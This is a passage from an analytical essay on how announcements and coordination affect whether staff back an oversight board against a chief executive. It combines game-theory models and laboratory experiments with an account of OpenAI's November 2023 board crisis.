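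Public information weakens the result further. Guimarães and Morris (2005) give the standard condition for a game in which an action succeeds only if a large enough share of people take it. Here, let that be the share of staff who must comply for the order to survive. Public information leaves everyone uncertain about this share, with a standard deviation of τ. Each person also has a private estimate with a standard deviation of σ. The game has a single equilibrium for every state of public information if and only if

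σ ≤ √(2π) × τ², or about 2.5τ².

Suppose public information leaves an uncertainty of 20 percentage points, so τ = 0.2. The limit on σ is then about 0.10, and there is only one equilibrium if staff's private estimates are off by 0.08. If a clear public statement halves the public uncertainty to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.025. Private errors of 0.08 now exceed the limit, so two stable outcomes can exist again. Clear public information can therefore make a company more dependent on expectations, whether it describes the oversight body as strong or weak, because a shared starting point helps people predict each other.

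### The extra weight of a public remark

Even where there is only one equilibrium, people give a public remark more weight than its information deserves. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied people who want to choose an action that suits the facts and is also close to what others choose. Each person sees one public signal and one private signal. Let α be the precision of the public signal, β the precision of the private one, and *k* the weight each person places on matching the others. In equilibrium the public signal gets a weight of

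α / (α + β(1 − *k*)).

Someone who cares only about the facts has *k* = 0 and weights the two signals by their precision. If the public remark is a quarter as precise as each person's own knowledge, its weight is 20%. With *k* = 0.8, the weight rises to about 56%. The extra weight is reasonable because the public remark is the better guide to what the others will do. But any mistake in it affects everyone's behaviour at once, while private mistakes tend to cancel out.

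Players in that game choose from a continuous range of actions, whereas an employee either stays or leaves. For either-or choices like this, Morris and Shin's survey of global games defines a "publicity multiplier". It compares how far a private signal must move to offset a change in the public signal when people have to guess what others will do and when they don't. In their investment example, if both signals have a standard deviation of 0.5, the multiplier can reach about 4.7. It is largest just before a second equilibrium appears, and very small when private information is much more accurate than public information. So a public remark about an oversight body should have little effect on people who have read the charter and know their colleagues well.

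Morris and Shin's survey describes Michael Chwe's study of advertising prices during the Super Bowl, the American football final, when each viewer knows that a vast number of others are watching. Advertisers paid more per viewer for large audiences if they sold things that people prefer to buy when others do, such as beer or Apple's Macintosh computer. Battery sellers have no such reason to pay extra. This is some evidence for the theory, though beer companies could have other reasons to advertise during the Super Bowl.

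### Why listeners discount reassurance

Company leaders have good reason to tell investors that an oversight body won't intervene. Suppose a company would be worth $50 billion without intervention, but investors see a 20% chance that the body will step in and cut its value by 30%. They should value the company 6%, or $3 billion, lower. If a reassuring statement reduces the chance to 5%, the discount shrinks to $750 million. The company gains $2.25 billion immediately, while any harm to the body's authority shows up only in a crisis that may never come. A chief executive whom the body could dismiss also gains job security.

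Investors can work this out too. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk from a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different result. In equilibrium the speaker reveals only a broad range in which the truth lies. The listener can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

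For instance, suppose the strength of an oversight body is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The chief executive knows it and always wants investors to believe a figure 0.1 below the truth. The most informative talk possible then has just two messages, "weak" for strengths below 0.7 and "strong" for those above. Investors who hear "weak" estimate 0.35, and those who hear "strong" estimate 0.85. At a true strength of 0.7, the executive would like them to believe 0.6, which is equally far from both estimates, so he has no reason to cheat. If he wants to understate the strength by 0.25 or more, he would call every oversight body weak, and investors would learn nothing.

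Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, note that treating all talk as meaningless is always an equilibrium, but find it absurd when speaker and listener want the same thing. They suggest that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. By that test, investors have little reason to believe a company that calls its own trust harmless while raising money. The company can still persuade them by pointing to an override in the charter, which they can check.

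If everyone fully discounts the company's remarks and knows that everyone else does too, *r* may not change. This is probably the best argument against worrying about downplaying, but the condition is hard to meet. An employee might believe none of what the company told its investors but suspect that a third of her colleagues believe all of it and will defy the order. If she previously expected 60% to comply, she now expects 40%, which is below the tipping point of 0.43, so she defies the order as well.

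Careful listeners can also fail to discount slanted information fully. Edmond (2007), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change*, modelled a government that slants the information reaching citizens who could overthrow it together. The citizens are rational and know about the slant, but the slant still improves the government's chances of survival if the citizens' signals are precise enough. The government exploits the differences between citizens' beliefs. A chief executive who slants what staff hear about an oversight body might benefit in the same way.

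### Telling investors one thing and staff another

A company may want investors to think its oversight body is weak, and regulators or safety-minded recruits to think it is strong. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when such a speaker can be believed. Their speaker knows which of two facts is true. For each fact and each audience, a number measures how much he gains or loses if that audience believes the truth rather than the opposite. He can speak honestly to one audience in private only if neither of its two numbers is negative. He can speak honestly to both in public only if, for each fact, the two audiences' numbers add up to at least zero.

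Suppose a company gains 2 if investors correctly believe its trust is weak and loses 2 if they correctly believe it is strong. It gains 3 if regulators correctly believe the trust is strong and loses 1 if they correctly believe it is weak. Mistaken beliefs have no effect on its payoff. In private, the company would tell investors "weak" and regulators "strong" whatever the truth, so neither should listen. In public, it must tell both the same thing. Honesty then gains it 3 − 2 = 1 if the trust is strong and 2 − 1 = 1 if it is weak, while a lie that both believed would gain it nothing, so both audiences can believe what it says.

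A second audience can also prevent honest communication. If the company would gain 1 from being honest with regulators whether the trust is strong or weak, it could tell them the truth in private. When investors are also listening, being honest about a strong trust gains the company 1 with regulators but loses it 2 with investors, so neither audience can learn anything from its public statements. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

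*How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) extends the analysis to a more general setting and, according to its abstract, finds that whenever private messages can inform both audiences, public ones can too. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, found that a speaker who needs to persuade only some listeners can gain credibility by telling the truth to some and lying to others. A chief executive who hopes to defeat a dismissal is in this position, because he does not need every employee to follow him.

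Separate messages also affect how far the damage spreads, and a remark meant for investors may do most of its harm when employees read it. In the earlier example, investors count for 0.2 of the support an order needs. If private reassurance leads everyone to expect no support from investors, and nothing else changes, overall support is 0.48 and the order still holds. If the reassurance then leaks and lowers expected compliance among staff from 60% to 45%, overall support drops to about 0.41 and the order fails.

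### Answering back

Downplaying may also lead the oversight body to defend itself. If trustees respond to the fall in *r* from 0.6 to 0.35 with a statement that brings it back to 0.45, the order narrowly holds again. They could instead make enforcement more likely, perhaps by agreeing a procedure with a regulator in advance. If that raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.35, the tipping point falls to about 0.27 and the order holds even at *r* = 0.35. The second response is more robust because it depends less on persuading people.

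However, a defence can backfire. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies a policymaker who can make an attack less attractive at a cost, such as a central bank raising interest rates to protect its currency. Very weak policymakers do not find this worthwhile and very strong ones do not need it, so a defence shows that the policymaker is somewhere in between. Speculators can respond to that information in more than one way.

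Suppose attacking costs each speculator 0.4 if the policymaker does nothing. In one equilibrium, speculators ignore any defence, so no policymaker mounts one, and every policymaker with a strength below 0.6 falls. In another, speculators back off when they see a defence that costs the policymaker 0.3, and only policymakers with a strength below 0.3 fall. Those between 0.3 and 0.6 survive or fall depending on how speculators expect one another to read the same defence. Trustees who hire lawyers and publish their powers could likewise look determined or frightened. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) gives a related example in which signalling helps a strong policymaker and harms a weak one when people's private information is poor.

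A weak oversight body may therefore prefer to keep quiet. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, modelled a regime and an opposition leader who can each try to influence citizens. When the regime is very strong or very weak, neither tries to persuade them, because the outcome is already settled. Near the point of collapse, the opposition leader speaks and the regime stays silent. If this carried over to companies, executives would do most of the talking when the oversight body's authority was closest to collapse.

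Two of their assumptions make the comparison doubtful. Citizens take every message at face value, which exaggerates the power of talk. The regime also gains almost nothing from surviving narrowly, so it has little reason to spend resources on a message that might save it. Trustees who believe their decision protects the public would care a great deal about a narrow win.

### A promise not to resist

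A chief executive can also strengthen the oversight body by promising publicly to leave if it dismisses him. In the model, this promise could raise *r* from 0.35 to 0.6, which reverses the effect of the earlier statement. It could also reduce what employees gain by defying the order, since they would have no leader to follow to a new firm. If *a* falls from 3 to 1, *p\** falls to 0.375 and the tipping point to 0.25. The order then holds even if *r* stays at 0.35.

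Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to talk about intentions, which help judge whether anyone should believe the promise. A message is "self-committing" if the speaker would want to carry it out once others believed it. The promise probably passes, because staff who expect the executive to go quietly will comply with the order, and he would then lose a fight. A message is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. The promise passes this test too on the day of a dismissal, because an executive who planned to fight would want staff to expect a fight. It may fail if made years earlier, because even an executive who intended to resist would want regulators and recruits to believe the promise and trust him.

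Farrell and Rabin discuss the same weakness in an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two hunters each get 9 if both hunt a stag. A hunter who hunts rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if the other also hunts rabbits. A hunter who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag, whatever she plans to do herself, so Aumann argued that saying "I will hunt stag" carries no information. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal.

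There is some reason to expect the promise to have more effect than downplaying. An executive who says the board can remove him is usually giving something up, whereas one who says it never would is asking people to believe something that benefits him. If he later refuses to leave, the promise also makes the breach obvious, and in Weingast's game people can more easily resist a clear breach together. But the promise binds only the person who makes it. Even if a dismissed executive says nothing, investors and senior staff can campaign for him, and if they offer everyone jobs at a new firm, *a* does not fall.

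### What the model leaves out

The model treats all employees alike, although some hold valuable shares or depend on the company for a visa. Differences between them do not remove the tipping point. Suppose employees' personal tipping points are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and everyone can watch an open letter collect signatures. If they start out expecting 45% to comply, only 42% want to. Once people see that, the figure falls to 36%, then 27%, then 11%, then zero. If they start out expecting 60%, the figure climbs until everyone complies.

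The model also assumes that each employee gives equal weight to what every other employee does, but most people watch their own team and a few senior colleagues. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) re-examines the usual view that public information works best where everyone has an equally strong need to coordinate. In a company, a statement that persuades a few respected engineers might have more effect than one that reaches the whole staff.

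The model holds *q* and *v* fixed, but enforcers and shareholders also react to what the staff do. Investors may be quicker to use an override when they see engineers leaving, and a regulator may hesitate to impose an order that would drive out the company's staff. Both effects would make expectations matter over a wider range than the three regions suggest, while a sense of duty to obey would narrow that range.

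Finally, an order in the model either stands or collapses, but real disputes often end in a bargain, such as the chief executive returning with a new board. An oversight body that expects to lose outright may settle early for part of what it wanted.

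## Laboratory tests of announcements and coordination

In the model above, a public statement can change how many colleagues an employee expects to obey an order. Real announcements are poor evidence for this assumption, because an authority that makes one can usually also punish people, and many listeners feel they ought to obey it regardless of punishment. In an experiment, researchers can hold the payoffs fixed, change only what people hear, and count how many act differently.

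### A spinner, a lottery winner and a quiz winner

McAdams and Nadler (2003) used a hawk-dove game in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*. In this game, two people want the same thing, and each must either insist on it or defer. The table gives the payoffs in dollars, with the row player's first.

| | Other defers | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **You defer** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **You insist** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

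Each player does better by doing the opposite of what the other does, as with the two peasants who both wanted the harvest. Two people who both claim to run a company are in a similar position if each would rather give way than wreck it.

The experiment involved 103 undergraduates. Eight of them acted as leaders, and the rest played about nine rounds, each against a new anonymous opponent. In some sessions, the players got no advice. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner before each round, and it pointed to one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other defers. In still others, a leader who had either won a lottery or scored well in a quiz about a recent election wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. Without telling the players, McAdams and Nadler gave the leaders the same recommendations the spinner had produced. All the players knew they could ignore the advice.

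| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Lottery winner | 74% |
| Quiz winner | 76% |

The 51% is the share of choices that would have matched the message if there had been one. With all three sources, choices matched the message clearly more often than that. They also matched more often when the message came from the quiz winner than when it came from the spinner, but the other differences between sources could be due to chance. The version published by McAdams and Nadler (2005) under the same main title reports the same pattern.

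Players had good reason to follow even a spinner. If an opponent insists half the time, insisting and deferring are both worth 50 cents on average. But if the spinner points to the outcome where the opponent insists, and such opponents do so 65% of the time, deferring is worth 35 cents and insisting only 5 cents. The message raised compliance about as much among players told to defer, the losing side, as among those told to insist.

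In the illustrative model, the damaging statement lowered expected compliance by 25 percentage points. The spinner changed behaviour by 14 points and the quiz winner by 25, so the model's figure is within the range observed in the laboratory. The comparison is loose because McAdams and Nadler measured what people did, not what they expected. Their participants also started with no guidance, whereas downplaying would weaken guidance that people already have.

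The players also came to see following the message as fair. On a seven-point fairness scale, they rated opponents who followed it 5.3 on average and opponents who ignored it 4.5. They thought it fair to insist only when the message had called for it. Earlier sections treated a sense of duty as separate from expectations about others, but in this experiment something like a duty arose from a random spin that everyone had seen. If that also happens in companies, a remark that weakens the shared expectation might weaken the sense of duty too.

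### Rules that nobody will enforce

A spinner is very different from a law or a charter, so in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler (2008) asked people to imagine two legal disputes. In one, a thief has sold the participant's stolen kitten to an innocent buyer, and the participant and the buyer both claim it. Some of the 361 adults learned that an old court case gave the cat to the buyer. They also learned that neither side could afford to sue and that the police would do nothing. In the other, 92 law students negotiated over what a party who broke a contract would have to pay. Some learned that the law's default rule matched what the other side wanted, although the parties were free to agree on something else.

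McAdams and Nadler ran each dispute in two forms. In the coordination form, both sides did worst if both insisted; the cat might be destroyed, for example. In the other form, a prisoner's dilemma, each side did best by insisting no matter what the other did. A law should reduce insistence in both forms if people defer to it out of respect, but only in the coordination form if they defer because they expect the other side to rely on it. The table shows how many people insisted.

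| | No rule | Rule favours the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat, coordination** | 44% | 27% |
| **Cat, prisoner's dilemma** | 66% | 64% |
| **Contract, coordination** | 72% | 42% |
| **Contract, prisoner's dilemma** | 90% | 78% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than McAdams and Nadler suggest. They write that the law had a significantly greater effect in the coordination games, which is true of the contract. In the cat dispute, however, the difference between the two forms was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), which they attribute to low statistical power. The participants also only imagined the disputes and had no money at stake.

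In the cat dispute, the 97 people who said they had chosen what they thought was deserved, just over a quarter of the total, hardly responded to the law. Most of them insisted even when that could have killed the cat. A dismissed chief executive may have supporters like this, who think the board treated him unjustly and don't much care what the charter says or what their colleagues will do. In the model's first company, where the tipping point was about 43%, an order could still stand if a quarter of the staff were certain to defy it, but fewer doubters among the others would be enough to defeat it.

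### Penalties too small to deter

Oversight bodies often have some power to punish, even if it is weak. *Expressive Law* (Bohnet and Cooter, 2003) tested whether a penalty too small to deter anyone can still change behaviour. In its coordination game, everyone in a group did best if all chose option R, but R was risky because it paid badly if most of the others chose L. Without a penalty, many groups got stuck on L.

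As McAdams and Nadler describe the design, Bohnet and Cooter then raised the payoff from L by 20 cents and added a 10% chance of a 200-cent punishment for choosing it. The expected punishment was 20 cents, so L paid the same on average as before, but significantly more people chose R. The same kind of penalty had no effect in a prisoner's dilemma or in a "crowding" game, where each player had one best choice regardless of the others. An earlier version of *Expressive Law* also reported that the penalty worked better when fewer people had to cooperate to move the group to the better outcome. This matches the model, in which an announcement needs to change expectations less if the tipping point is low.

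McAdams and Nadler have doubts about the design. The instructions said that choosing L "will be punished", so participants may have avoided it because it sounded wrong or because they wanted to please the researchers. But then they should have avoided it in the other two games as well, and they didn't. Risk aversion is harder to rule out. People who dislike risk would see a small chance of losing 200 cents as worse than a certain loss of 20, so for them the penalty really did make L less attractive.

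The source of a rule may also matter. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld, described by McAdams and Nadler, groups of three decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Individuals always made more money by holding back, even when they faced a mild penalty for it. When the group had voted for the penalty, members contributed three times as much as they did with no penalty or with the same penalty imposed from outside. McAdams and Nadler suggest that people see a vote for the rule as a sign that the voter means to contribute. Staff who never voted for an oversight body, and perhaps joined without reading about it, don't have this evidence of one another's intentions.

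### Resisting a leader who wrongs one person

In all these games, the message came from outside and the players could not talk to one another. Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, let players talk. They used Weingast's game of a leader and two groups, with one person in place of each group. When the leader takes from a person, that person loses 6 and the leader gains 3. If the leader takes from only one, he passes 1 of his 3 to the other. As before, resistance works only if both resist.

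If everyone is selfish, talk should make no difference when the leader takes from one person, because the bystander still has no reason to resist. But when the two people could send each other non-binding messages about their intentions, the share of cases in which the leader took from nobody rose from 7% to between 25% and 37%. When leaders could see the messages, they used them to choose their victims.

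In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) followed this with 378 more students at two universities, most of whom stayed in the same group for several rounds. In the first ten rounds, some leaders took from both people at once, and the two joined forces and defeated them 69% of the time. After that, about 95% of the leaders who took anything chose a single victim. This supports Weingast's view that resistance is much easier when a ruler has wronged everybody.

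Repetition helped less than he had hoped. Among strangers who could not send messages, leaders took from someone in 92.5% of the later rounds. In groups that stayed together for all 50 rounds, they still did so in 67.4%. Cason and Mui point out that repetition also lets the leader remember who resisted. In one set of eight-round games, they looked at nine cases where only the bystander had resisted in the first round and the leader kept taking in most later rounds. In eight of them, the leader made that bystander the next victim. When the researchers shuffled the players' labels so that leaders couldn't tell who had resisted, bystanders resisted 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%.

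A senior engineer who backs the board against a popular chief executive runs the same risk if the executive returns. This is the loss *c* in the model, and the experiment suggests that people take it into account. More people might therefore declare support for the board in a confidential count than in an open letter.

Private messages helped more reliably than a history of resistance. With messages, the rate at which leaders took from someone fell to 75.3% among strangers and to under 45% in groups that stayed together. When the victim and the bystander both said they would resist, both did so in 48% to 70% of cases, depending on the treatment. When the bystander did not promise to resist, both resisted in at most 4% of cases, even if the victim had promised.

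The bystander's promise was informative because he stood to gain from the theft. If the same is true in companies, trustees who insist their powers are real will persuade few people. An investor who likes the chief executive's plans but says she would accept his dismissal should persuade many more. By the same reasoning, the trustees would suffer most if someone the staff had expected to support them said he would not.

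### From students to staff

The participants differ from the staff of an AI company. *Focal Point Theory Test of Behavior and Attitudes* (Nadler and McAdams, 2009) describes those in the hawk-dove experiment as a convenience sample of University of Illinois undergraduates. In the example above, a player who ignored the spinner gave up about 30 cents. An engineer who misjudges her colleagues could lose her job or a large holding of shares, so she will look for better evidence than a single announcement. She can also ask her colleagues what they plan to do. Cason and Mui's results suggest that such conversations matter a great deal, but the conversations could either strengthen or cancel an announcement's effect.

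The players also knew every payoff exactly, so the message could affect only what they expected each other to do. A remark about a real trust may also give some listeners new information, which would probably make it more powerful than the message in the laboratory.

Rival messages are a more serious problem. McAdams and Nadler deliberately left them out, and they note that a law may fail to coordinate people if it is unclear, little known, or in conflict with an existing custom. In a fight over a dismissal, the custom is to obey the chief executive. An experiment with two spinners that pointed to different outcomes would be closer to such a fight.

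The leaders in the hawk-dove game were also neutral. They earned more when more pairs followed their message, whichever player it favoured, whereas directors and chief executives badly want one side to win. McAdams and Nadler describe a study by Schotter and Sopher in which advisers did have a stake. People played a game of conflicting interests once, then advised the player who took over their role, and they earned money when that player did well. The advice strongly influenced the new players even though it was private, which shows that a message can change behaviour without becoming common knowledge. A speaker whose interests conflict with the listener's would presumably have less influence, as the theory of cheap talk predicts.

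The messages in these experiments pointed players towards an outcome or helped them resist a leader. None of the researchers told players that an authority they had been following was weak, as downplaying does. Downplaying could have a smaller effect than the original announcement if people stick to a habit that has served them well, or a larger one if a single public expression of doubt is enough to make everyone wary. McAdams and Nadler's design could be adapted to test this. After several rounds in which most players followed the spinner, the experimenter would announce to some groups that players often ignore it, and tell players in other groups the same thing privately.

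## OpenAI, November 2023: the board dismisses its chief executive

Unlike the laboratory spinner, OpenAI's board had legal backing when it dismissed its chief executive, but within three days about 97% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. The idea that the company had downplayed the board's control does not explain this threat well, because the company had told its investors and staff in writing that the board was in control, and its chief executive had said so publicly.

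### A right that everyone had signed up to

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019 to pay for staff and computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that the nonprofit's board would control the business. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, which sets out that mission, came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork opened with these warnings in large purple boxes. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that the operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

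Investors had no override either. The directors did not answer to shareholders at all, as Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis.

In June 2023, an interviewer asked the chief executive, Sam Altman, whether people should trust him. He said they shouldn't and added, as quoted by Fast Company Middle East, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." He owned no shares in the company. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, explained that Altman had originally declined a stake so that most of the board would be independent of the business. Altman described the board's right to fire him, but he did not promise to leave without protest if the directors used it.

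### Preparing in secret

Much of what is known about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. Witnesses gave depositions in 2025, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Both sides questioned witnesses under oath about the dismissal, although Musk's claims did not depend on whether it was justified.

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until a series of departures left a majority of the board "not obviously friendly with Sam".

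At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed the dismissal on 16 November.

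The secrecy kept Altman from stopping the directors, but it also meant that almost nobody was ready to support them. According to Brockman, Murati was the only manager who knew beforehand (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, yet Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard only a minute before the public did.

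The directors do not seem to have thought they needed allies. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale, the law firm the next board hired to review the episode, concluded that the board had not expected to destabilise the company. The directors apparently assumed that the order would fall inside Barnard's zone of indifference.

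### Friday and Saturday: the first people to move

On Friday 17 November, the board announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. In the same statement (OpenAI, 2023), it named Murati interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee.

Brockman resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three colleagues followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Everyone else now knew that some of the most senior technical people would rather leave than accept the decision, and the board had given staff no facts to weigh against the resignations.

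Altman and Brockman may also have given staff their own account. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If these second-hand reports were accurate, the two men were asking staff to see the board as the party that had broken the rules, which is the alternative reading of Weingast's game described earlier.

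Altman gave a different account of the first day at Davos two months later, saying he had thought "this is the structure" and started planning what to do next. Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*, quotes him as saying that the board "did have all of the power there". He said he did not consider returning until some directors called on Saturday morning.

That call may have been the board's most damaging move. Fan and Nguyen cite same-day reports that the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees. An employee inclined to accept Murati as chief executive now had to consider that Altman might be back in charge by Monday and might remember who had supported whom. In the earlier model, hesitant directors have the same effect as an override, and this board's hesitation became public within about a day.

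It is unclear how serious the directors were about taking Altman back. He later texted Murati that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and he told Bloomberg that their eventual choice of someone else was "real deception", as Quartz reported. The four directors were under pressure and may simply have disagreed with one another.

The board also considered merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal under which Anthropic's leaders would take over. He did not know which company had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the proposal and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger could have given the board new managers and another team of researchers, which might have made it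 less dependent on the existing staff.

At a meeting that weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled that Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. Her answer had some basis in the documents everyone had signed, which put the Charter ahead of anyone's financial stake. But it gave staff, who were trying to guess what the board would do next, a reason to think the directors would let the company fail. Staff soon cited the remark in their letter.

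### Sunday night: two new offers

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The board turned him down and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, making him OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. In a message to staff, it called its decision "the only path" to defend the mission. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name to a statement, apparently this one.

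She and Altman exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She wrote that the directors had told her why he could not be chief executive. She also said that things looked "very bad" and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Field places these messages at about 2.30 on Monday morning. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) puts Shear's appointment on Sunday night, so the timestamps may come from another time zone.

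Murati knew things that hardly anyone else on the staff knew, including that her complaints and screenshots had helped to persuade the board, and she could have told her colleagues so. Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief unless the board made its decision legitimate, and did not see that her own support would help to do that. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, without realising "that she was the wind". Murati was in the position of the large trader in Corsetti and colleagues' currency model. She testified that her complaints were about management, and she might reply that criticising a chief executive is not the same as asking for his dismissal.

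Nadella then announced overnight that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft, and that any of their colleagues could join. Microsoft offered to match their pay. The American Bazaar reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft's lawyers had finished the work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal. Microsoft was therefore preparing the offer while the board was still talking to Altman. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella wanted, in his words, to "hang on to the band" and to keep its members from going to Google, joining Musk or starting their own company.

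Salesforce's chief executive also publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and the founder of the start-up Inflection invited them to "come run with us". An engineer who went to Salesforce might have gone alone, whereas Microsoft offered to let the whole staff keep working together under the same leaders. Microsoft's offer was therefore worth more to each person the more colleagues accepted it.

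### Monday: 747 signatures

Some employees stayed up all night arguing about what to do, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and dozens posted the same sentence online: "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Posting it was easy and let colleagues see who else was willing to leave. Hundreds had already used heart symbols in a similar way.

On Monday employees published a letter to the board, with Murati's name first. The signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and that they would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. They complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations. They also repeated the remark about the mission and said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for them all.

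Support for the letter grew quickly. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the letter when it had nearly 500 signatures. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 on Tuesday, but that count was probably out of date by then. The table gives each count as a share of 770 employees.

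| Report | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Neowin, Monday | nearly 500 | about 65% |
| Fan and Nguyen, Monday | nearly 670 | about 87% |
| Good Morning America, Tuesday | at least 725 | about 94% |
| The Irish Times, end of Monday | 747 | about 97% |

Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. He texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The revolt therefore had some direction from the top, although that alone would hardly have produced 747 signatures.

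Sutskever was one of the signatories. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides, and on Monday he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. His switch changed very little legally, because the other three directors were still a majority of the four-member board, but insiders took it as a sign of how the dispute would end. When Murati told Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, that the board was close to resigning, he asked, "For real this time?" She said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed.

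At the trial, Sutskever said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In his deposition, he denied having worried that weekend about losing his shares. He had some reason to be kind to the company, since his stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But he did not withdraw his criticism of Altman.

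### The settlement

The three remaining directors held out through Monday and were ready to find out whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times. Some investors were considering legal action, and an early backer, Vinod Khosla, called on Shear to step down. Nadella said he would support Altman whether he worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got his board seat back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although the staff had demanded that all the directors resign, and was joined by the former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The new board agreed to an independent review.

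Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, of whom his group vetoed at least two, though he called its input "suggestions". In a message to staff, which he and Taylor published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman said that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the review.

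### Was safety the reason?

WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm had read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, so its finding deserves considerable weight. But the committee that hired it consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a short summary of the review. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence.

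The testimony connects trust and safety more closely than the summary does. In his report to the board, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal department saw no need for OpenAI's safety board to review a new model, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom.

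Toner also said that no single act caused the dismissal. In testimony quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026), she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman spoke of misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

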